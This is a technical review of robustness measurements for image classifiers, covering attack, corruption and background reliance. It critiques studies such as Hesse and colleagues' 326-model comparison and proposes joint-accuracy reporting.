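Published image classifiers that are more robust to corruption also tend to rely less on the background, but robustness to attack does not follow such a simple pattern. The broadest evidence comes from Hesse and colleagues, who measured nine qualities of 326 ImageNet models: the three kinds of robustness, clean accuracy, accuracy on unfamiliar styles such as sketches, calibration, balance between classes, preference for shape over texture, and number of parameters.

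### How the three scores work

The attack score combines two attacks with an l-infinity budget of 8/255: the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, known as FGSM, and ten steps of PGD. With $A$ for clean accuracy, the three scores are

$$\text{attack}=\sqrt{\frac{A_{\text{FGSM}}}{A}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{PGD}}}{A}},\qquad \text{corruption}=\frac{A_{\text{ImageNet-C}}}{A},\qquad \text{object focus}=1-(A_{\text{same}}-A_{\text{random}})$$

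Object focus is thus one minus the background gap on ImageNet-9.

Suppose a network has 80% clean accuracy, 40% under FGSM and 10% under PGD. The ratios to clean accuracy are 0.5 and 0.125, and the attack score is 0.25. PGD alone would give 0.125, so including the weaker attack makes networks look more robust.

The score measures accuracy under two particular attacks, not certified accuracy. The other multi-model studies discussed below don't measure certified accuracy either, so they don't show whether it rises with the other scores.

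### Correlations across 326 models

A rank correlation compares the order of the models on two scores. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| | Attack | Corruption | Object focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Attack | | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Corruption | | | 0.64 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant except the 0.01 between attack and corruption robustness (p = 0.84). Object focus also correlates with every other quality except calibration error. Hesse and colleagues suggest that networks with better object focus may learn higher-level concepts instead of surface patterns.

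Clean accuracy is a simpler candidate, because it correlates with all three scores and could link them by itself. A partial correlation removes the influence of a third variable:

$$r_{12\cdot3}=\frac{r_{12}-r_{13}\,r_{23}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{13}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}}$$

After controlling for clean accuracy, the correlation between corruption robustness and object focus falls from 0.64 to 0.36, and the correlation between attack robustness and object focus falls from 0.45 to 0.21. The correlation between attack robustness and corruption robustness becomes −0.37, so among models of similar clean accuracy, those with better attack scores tended to do worse on corrupted images.

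### Changing one thing at a time

Hesse and colleagues also compared matched groups of models that differ mainly in one respect. A dagger marks a difference with a p-value below 0.05.

| Change | Pairs | Clean accuracy | Attack | Corruption | Object focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More training data, convolutional networks | 14 | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.93 → 0.95 |
| More training data, transformers | 16 | 0.81 → 0.84† | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.95 |
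| Self-supervised start, then training of the whole network | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84† | 0.16 → 0.24† | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.93 → 0.95† |
| Self-supervised start, then training of the last layer only | 13 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.20 → 0.10† | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.93 → 0.88 |
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.82 → 0.74† | 0.12 → 0.52† | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.94 → 0.93 |
| A1 training recipe | 19 | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47† | 0.50 → 0.06† | 0.92 → 0.92 |

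Self-supervised training teaches a network from images without labels, for example by making it fill in hidden patches. All three robustness scores rose when developers then trained the whole network on ImageNet's labels, but fell when they trained only the last layer. A collection that includes both kinds of network will show positive correlations between the scores, even if no kind of robustness helps produce another. More training data raised the corruption score and object focus together but did little to raise the attack score.

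The small average fall in the corruption score with adversarial training isn't statistically significant. But the score fell in ten of the 11 pairs of networks, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time if the pairs were independent. Some pairs share the same ordinary network, so they aren't fully independent, but the small loss is probably real. The score also understates the extra mistakes on corrupted images, because clean accuracy fell too. Multiplying the average corruption score by the average clean accuracy gives about 54% accuracy on corrupted images for the ordinary networks and 46% for the adversarially trained ones.

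Object focus fell in only two of the pairs, stayed the same in seven and rose slightly in two. It fell from 0.93 to 0.88 for ResNet-50 and from 0.94 to 0.91 for a Wide ResNet-50. So ResNet-50's background gap grew from 7 to 12 points, a large change given that most models differ by only a few points.

### The A1 recipe under a stronger attack

The A1, A2 and A3 recipes combine modern training techniques and differ mainly in length, with 600, 300 and 100 passes through the training images. Across 19 network designs, their average attack scores were 0.47, 0.41 and 0.32, compared with 0.12 for the usual training. Their corruption scores were 0.06, 0.06 and 0.04, compared with 0.50. Hesse and colleagues believe that these recipes move the decision boundaries further from the training images but make the network overfit to images like these.

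If so, the gain should persist under a stronger attack. With AutoAttack, the average score was 0.05 for each recipe and 0.03 for standard training. The difference is still statistically significant, so in that sense the conclusion holds, but the gain fell from 0.35 to 0.02. Adversarially trained networks scored 0.68.

The AutoAttack budget was apparently smaller, too. Adversarially trained networks scored higher under AutoAttack than under the two weaker attacks (0.68 against 0.52), which is hard to explain if the budgets were the same. Their AutoAttack scores fit published results for a budget of 4/255. The A1 networks therefore failed even though the attack budget was probably half as large.

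The original attack score also gives an implausible ranking. SeNet154, a convolutional network, scores 0.69 with the A1 recipe, more than the 0.60 of an adversarially trained Swin-L. Croce and colleagues chose AutoAttack for RobustBench because of overestimates like this. One possible cause is that the recipes use a multi-label objective, which treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question. The cross-entropy loss that guides FGSM and PGD may work poorly on networks trained this way, though this needs testing.

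Hesse and colleagues preferred the weaker attacks because AutoAttack reduced the scores of nearly all ordinary networks to below 0.1, which left little difference between them. This is a practical choice for ranking many models, but the low scores are the correct result when testing whether these networks can withstand an attacker.

### Is the loss on corrupted images real?

A corruption score of 0.06 is very low; even AlexNet scores 0.34. A network would score 0.06 if it kept 90% of its accuracy at the five levels of brightness change and misclassified every image with any other corruption.

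Some networks with ordinary training have similar scores in the same study:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet-Y, 3.2 GF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| RegNet-Y, 4 GF | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| RegNet-Y, 8 GF | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

The three RegNets belong to one family and differ mainly in size, and ResNet-50d is a slightly modified ResNet-50. There is no obvious reason why the middle RegNet should fail on nearly all corrupted images when the smaller and larger ones keep more than half their accuracy. Overfitting from the A1 recipe can't explain it, since none of these networks were trained with that recipe.

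An error in the test seems more likely, perhaps in how the program prepared the images for certain networks. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, warn that some published results aren't comparable because the images were prepared inconsistently. In later tests of corruption robustness, Yang and colleagues measured a better mCE for ResNet-50 with modern training than with the original training, though the modern training may not have been A1. A simple check would be to run an A1 network on the mildest brightness changes, which barely affect any classifier. If the network failed there, the test would almost certainly be at fault.

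Until someone does this, the A1 result is not good evidence of a trade-off, because the better attack score comes mostly from weak attacks and the lower corruption score is probably wrong.

These doubts also apply to the correlation of 0.01. The three recipes account for 57 of the 326 models, and their high attack scores and very low corruption scores pull the correlation down. All 57 are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet alone, the group in which Hesse and colleagues found a negative correlation. That negative correlation disappeared for convolutional networks trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection, and the correlation was positive for transformers.

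Repeating the calculation with AutoAttack doesn't remove the problem. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, and under AutoAttack most models score so close to zero that a few images can change that order.

### The same benchmark, read across and down

Hesse and colleagues contrast their result with *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, which they cite as finding a positive correlation between robustness to attack and robustness to corruption. When they used a similar set of models, they got a correlation of 0.65. But the 2023 version of that study concludes that the two kinds of robustness trade off within a given design.

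The study tested 55 ImageNet models, including ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same designs. The table gives the corruption results converted to mCE, where lower is better, and the models' accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 in per cent.

| Design | mCE, ordinary training | mCE, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 84.7 | 34.1 |
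| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 75.6 | 46.7 |
| ViT-B | 65.7 | 63.4 | 49.7 |
| Swin-B | 54.4 | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 44.6 | 59.3 | 60.1 |

Each row shows how adversarial training changed one design. It worsened mCE for four of these five designs, and for 10 of the 11 that the researchers trained adversarially themselves and could compare with an ordinary version. The exception was ViT-B, and the researchers suggest that the attacked images served as useful extra training data for it.

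The last two columns give the opposite impression, because the networks that withstand attacks best also have the lowest mCE. Across all 19 adversarially trained networks in the study, the rank correlation between accuracy under attack and corruption robustness is 0.98. Better designs have higher clean accuracy, which raises both scores, and the study doesn't divide either score by clean accuracy.

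The correlation is useful for choosing among robust networks that are already trained, since the best of them under attack, Swin-L, is also the best on corrupted images. A developer deciding whether to add adversarial training to a ConvNeXt-L needs the comparison within that model's row, which predicts that mCE will worsen by almost 15 points.

Even the ranking of models under attack depends on the attack budget. A ResNet-152 trained against attacks of 16/255 was less accurate than one trained at 4/255 when both were attacked at 4/255 (41.0% against 46.7%), but more accurate when both were attacked at 8/255. The study therefore plots accuracy over a range of budgets. Correlations from two sets of models could differ just because the testers chose different budgets.

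The trade-off also does not hold for every distribution shift. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, toys and other renditions, from 35.4% to 40.3%. The researchers attribute such gains to the models' greater reliance on shape.

### Reliance on the background

The same distinction explains how attack score and object focus can have a correlation of 0.45 even though Moayeri and colleagues found evidence that adversarial training can increase reliance on the background. Few of the 326 models had adversarial training, so the correlation mostly describes differences among ordinary networks. Those with better training or more accurate designs often scored higher on both measures. The correlation doesn't predict how adversarial training would change one of these networks.

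The matched pairs address that question directly, and they agree with the earlier findings for ResNets. The average change is only 0.01 because it includes ConvNeXts and transformers, which showed no increase in background reliance. Low clean accuracy could help explain the difference between designs, since less accurate networks tend to have larger background gaps, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50 had the lowest clean accuracy of the 11, at 64% and 68%. But the size of the accuracy loss can't be the whole reason, because ConvNeXt-S lost ten points of clean accuracy, as the Wide ResNet-50 did, and its object focus stayed at 0.94.

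The choice of norm probably isn't the reason either, because the two ResNets appear to have been trained with the l-infinity norm, like the newer networks. But with only two ResNets, we can't tell from these pairs whether the design, the training details or the final accuracy matters most. The pairs also don't test l2 training, which had the clearest effect in the experiments by Moayeri and colleagues.

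### Keeping the design fixed

Comparing many networks with the same design and training images removes some common causes. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet without outside data. The networks differed in augmentation, training objective and recipe, and some were adversarially trained with various budgets in both norms.

Accuracy under PGD was unrelated to most of the other test results. Clean accuracy had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with the other tests, excluding PGD and a set of pictures with altered textures. ImageNet-C-bar, the set of newer corruptions, predicted the other results slightly better, at 0.83. Many relationships that earlier studies had reported between networks' visual preferences and their robustness disappeared when the networks being compared had the same design.

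This supports the view that differences in design create part of the correlation between attack and corruption robustness in mixed collections. The result is still a correlation, and it depends on which training methods the collection includes. For example, adding more adversarially trained networks would weaken the link between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, or make it negative. The collection also includes a version of the A3 recipe, and PGD was the only attack, so some scores for accuracy under attack may be too high here too. None of the tests isolates the background.

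### Vision-language models

Even the link between accuracy and corruption robustness may be weaker for models that combine images and text. Erol cites a benchmark with 14 corruptions and seven sets of tasks in which the two were only weakly correlated. The correlation was 0.62 for the 326 image classifiers.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares five image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers for the language model. One is ordinary CLIP, and some of the other four were trained to resist attacks. The paper tests models with these encoders on attacked and corrupted images, but five encoders are too few for a rank correlation to show much about whether the two kinds of robustness rise together. It also reports that adding random noise to the input greatly improved how models with ordinary CLIP performed under attack and hardly affected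 clean accuracy. Such a gain is convincing only if the attack accounts for the noise, as Athalye and colleagues' attacks on randomized defences did.

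## How should results on several kinds of robustness be reported together?

A developer can't work out from correlations across hundreds of models how often one particular model will be right. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of a set of images when fog is added, 75% when the background is changed and 60% under attack. The share of images it gets right in all three tests could be anything from 15% to 60%.

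With 20 images, these scores mean four mistakes in fog, five with new backgrounds and eight under attack. If every mistake falls on a different image, 17 images have a mistake and only three (15%) have none. If the mistakes overlap as much as possible, they all fall on the same eight images, and the other 12 (60%) pass every test. For $k$ tests with accuracies $a_1,\dots,a_k$, the limits are

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j-(k-1)\Big)\ \le\ \text{share right in every test}\ \le\ \min_j a_j$$

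If the mistakes were independent, the share of pictures that pass all three tests would be 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.60, or 36%. The share is probably higher for real models, because some pictures are hard under any conditions, but nobody can calculate it from the three scores alone.

### Joint accuracy

The remedy is to record the result of each test for each image and count the images that pass them all. For $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, this joint accuracy is

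$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[f(c_i(x_i))=y_i]\cdot\mathbf 1[f(b_i(x_i))=y_i]\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{no attack on } x_i \text{ succeeds}]$$

where $c_i$ is a corruption drawn at random for image $i$ and $b_i$ gives it a new background. For a certified model, the last factor can instead require a correct label with a certified radius of at least a stated size. A stricter tester could demand the right answer on all 75 corrupted versions of an image, which would give a much lower figure, so the rule has to accompany the score.

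AutoAttack combines its four attacks this way, but published scores for the three kinds of robustness rarely allow the same calculation because they usually come from different sets of photographs. The labels can also differ, since ImageNet-9 has nine instead of ImageNet's 1,000. A tester would have to use one set of photographs with outlined objects and the same labels for all three tests.

### Dividing by clean accuracy

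Many studies divide accuracy on altered images by clean accuracy. Hesse and colleagues do this for attacks and corruptions, and *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) does it for distribution shifts. The division can reverse a ranking:

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 63% | 0.70 |
| Model B | 75% | 56% | 0.75 |

Model B loses a smaller share of its accuracy under corruption, but it misclassifies 44 of every 100 corrupted images, while model A misclassifies 37. The share of accuracy lost is useful for studying how corruption affects a network, but model A is the better choice for sorting corrupted photographs.

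The ratio is also easy to mistake for the share of right answers that stay right. For the 13 vision-language models that Sui and colleagues tested, only 77% of the originally right answers stayed right under corruption, but answers that became right under corruption raised the ratio to 0.86. A ratio can also exceed 1. Hesse and colleagues give CLIP-L/14 a score of 1.04 on sketches and other unfamiliar styles, because its accuracy there is slightly higher than on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

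Effective robustness is an alternative to the ratio. Using a large group of models, the tester fits a line that predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on ordinary ones, then reports how far a model lies above the line. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this to accuracy under attack. One network trained against attacks that look small to people was 1.6 percentage points above the line, while a network with standard adversarial training was only 0.2 above it. Yet the first network was less accurate under attack on shifted images, at 16.8% compared with 30.2% for the second. Effective robustness also depends on which models the tester used to fit the line. Neither effective robustness nor the ratio can replace the plain accuracies.

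### The QUBA score

Hesse and colleagues combined their nine measurements into one number, the QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy). A plain average wouldn't work, because a calibration error is typically around 0.004 and a parameter count runs to tens of millions. An average of ranks would ignore the size of the differences between models, and ranks change whenever somebody adds a model. QUBA instead expresses each measurement $s_i$ as a number of standard deviations $\sigma_i$ above or below the average $\mu_i$ of their collection:

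$$\text{QUBA}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9}w_i\,\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The sign is reversed for calibration error and number of parameters because lower values are better. The weights $w_i$ are 1/3 each for robustness to attack, to corruption and to unfamiliar styles; 1/2 each for object focus and preference for shape; and 1 each for clean accuracy, calibration, balance between classes and number of parameters.

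These weights add up to 6, so the attack score makes up one eighteenth of the total weight and the number of parameters makes up one sixth. If adversarial training improves a network's attack score by three standard deviations, lowers its clean accuracy by one, and changes nothing else, its QUBA score stays the same.

The five highest scores went to these models:

| Model | QUBA | Clean accuracy | Attack | Corruption | Object focus |
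|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B/14 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Hiera-B-Plus | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Hiera-B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The winner has the lowest attack score of the five models, and all five have attack scores far below that of the average adversarially trained network. Their QUBA scores are therefore not a good reason to choose any of them when attacks are expected.

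### One score or a profile?

There is still a case for a combined score. Comparing 326 models across nine columns requires weighing the columns somehow, and a formula at least makes the weights public and lets users change them. When Hesse and colleagues doubled the weight of one measurement or group at a time, EVA02-B/14 stayed first in five of the resulting rankings. The ranking changed little when the averages and standard deviations came from random sets of 100 models, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

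A combined score loses less information when its parts tend to improve together. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that training methods that helped with one distribution shift tended to help with others. It didn't test attacks, however, and robustness to attacks is the least likely to improve along with the other kinds. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) found less agreement even without attacks. It used an image generator to apply realistic changes at gradually increasing strengths, and the ranking of more than 40 classifiers varied with the type of change and its strength.

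The better argument for a profile, meaning a separate score for each test, is that readers can compute a combined score from it but can't recover the profile from that score. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) provides both. It reports separate results for clean images, corrupted images and two attacks, then averages each model's rank across seven datasets.

### Attacks on shifted images

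Neither a profile nor joint accuracy measures robustness to changes that occur together. A classifier may recognise the gull in fog and withstand an attack on the clear photograph, yet fail when someone attacks the foggy one.

Li and colleagues tested this with 706 models. For each dataset, they used 79 sets of images, 75 made by applying the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities and four made up of other real images. They attacked the images in every set within the perturbation budget used in training. AutoAttack would have been too slow, so they used an attack that gave similar results and was about 32 times as fast. In a separate test on the original images, they used six unfamiliar attacks, including ones with larger budgets, a different norm, colour changes and small movements of pixels.

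The table gives accuracy in per cent for some CIFAR-10 models, labelled by training method. The attack budget is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm.

| Method | Clean | Shifted | Attacked | Shifted and attacked | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 |
| HAT | 88.1 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 35.1 | 30.2 |
| HE | 85.1 | 66.9 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

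The shift alone lowers BDM's accuracy by 17.2 points, and the attack alone lowers it by 22.5. Together they lower it by 48.8 points, about nine more than the sum of the separate drops. CARD-Deck, which led RobustBench's separate ranking for corruption, has almost no accuracy under attack. The small-budget adversarial training that Kireev and colleagues developed against corruptions also has only 0.1% accuracy under attack.

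On average, accuracy under attack fell by 18 points on shifted CIFAR-10 images and by 27 on shifted ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 30 points under fog and 32 under contrast changes. HAT's accuracy fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of nine, and Li and colleagues don't explain why.

Their overall ranking averages the last two columns, which again hides a weakness. HE ranks 70th under the usual attack but third overall, entirely because of its results on the unfamiliar attacks, even though it is 12 points behind BDM on shifted images.

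For most shifts, accuracy under attack on the shifted images rose almost linearly with accuracy under attack on the original images. Li and colleagues extended this trend to a network with 100% accuracy under attack on the original images, and predicted that it would reach only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. For fog on ImageNet, a ten-point gain on the original images goes with a gain of about one point on the foggy ones. No existing network is close to 100% on the original images, so these figures are extrapolations rather than proven limits. The linear fit is also weakest for noise, fog and contrast.

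### Several types of attack

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks, covering nine types at 20 strengths each. Besides changes limited by a norm, the attacks included colour shifts, elastic stretching and changes to the data in a JPEG file.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues divided each model's accuracy under an attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained specifically against that attack. If the ResNet-18 reaches 50% and the tested model 30%, the ratio is 60%. The best average ratio was 67.76%, but the best worst-case ratio was only 3.30%. That means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. The three models with the best worst-case ratios ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average ratio and had the lowest clean accuracy.

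The worst-case ratio is calculated from one attack at a time. An attacker who could choose the best of the 180 attacks for each image would cause at least as many errors as any single attack. Dai and colleagues allow this choice only between two attacks that limit how different an image looks. They count an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under both.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) addresses part of the problem by updating a model as new types of attack appear. But *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) concludes that earlier methods for resisting a range of threats have brought only limited gains.

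Tests without attacks have also begun to combine changes. *GlobalForge* (2026) tests detectors of AI-generated images on images put through up to five degradations in a row, such as repeated compression and resizing. Jeon and colleagues combined spurious correlations with other shifts in more than 100,000 experiments. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but once a spurious correlation was present, adding another shift barely lowered accuracy. That comparison relied mainly on simple drawn shapes and portraits, and only 1% of the training images broke the correlation. Other shifts might lower accuracy more if the correlation were weaker.

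### Was it the same model throughout?

A paper on randomized smoothing may give a corruption score for the base classifier and a certificate for the smoothed one, but neither result applies to the other classifier. Results reported together must be for the same classifier at the same noise level. Tables that use the best noise level for each radius don't meet this condition.

Testing the smoothed classifier on everything is possible but slow. At the speeds Cohen and colleagues measured, one graphics card would take six and a half days to classify all 3.75 million ImageNet-C images, using 100 noisy copies of each. Certifying them all would take 13 years, so testers have to work with a sample.

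### Which attack or guarantee?

A certified accuracy means little without its norm, radius and failure probability, and an accuracy under attack needs its norm, budget and the name of the attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compared networks from RobustBench on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Under PGD with 100 steps, a Wide ResNet-50 scored 48.4% and a small transformer 46.0%. Under AutoAttack, the transformer scored higher, with 43.1% against 42.4%.

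### How many images?

If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images right, the standard error of $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 60% certified accuracy on 500 images, this is 2.2 percentage points, so the accuracy on all such images could plausibly be from about 56% to 64%. With 100 images the standard error is 4.9 points, and with 10,000 it is 0.5.

Two models can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same images, because only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose one model gets 300 of 500 right and another gets 315. If the second is right on 20 images that the first gets wrong, and wrong on five that the first gets right, the three-point difference has a standard error of 1.0 points and is unlikely to be chance. If those counts are 65 and 50 instead, the difference is still three points, but its standard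 error is 2.1 points. Readers can check this only if the testers publish each model's result on every image, which would also let readers calculate joint accuracy.

The standard error doesn't include variation between training runs. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* trains each model five times and reports the spread across runs, but cautions that five runs don't give a formal measure of uncertainty.

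### Did the training data contain the test?

A paper that reports corruption scores should state which corruptions the developers used in training, including the training of any network whose outputs the model learned to copy. *BIRD* (2025) trains "teacher" networks on the main ImageNet-C corruptions, transfers their robustness to "student" networks, and tests the students on the four extra ImageNet-C types. This is better than testing on the training corruptions, but the extra types closely resemble the main ones. For models trained on web images, a test with unusual distortions, such as LAION-C, is more informative.

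The same check applies to attacks. MultiRobustBench lists the share of its 180 attacks that each model's training covered. That share was 8.8% for the model with the best average result and 11.6% for the model with the best worst-case result.
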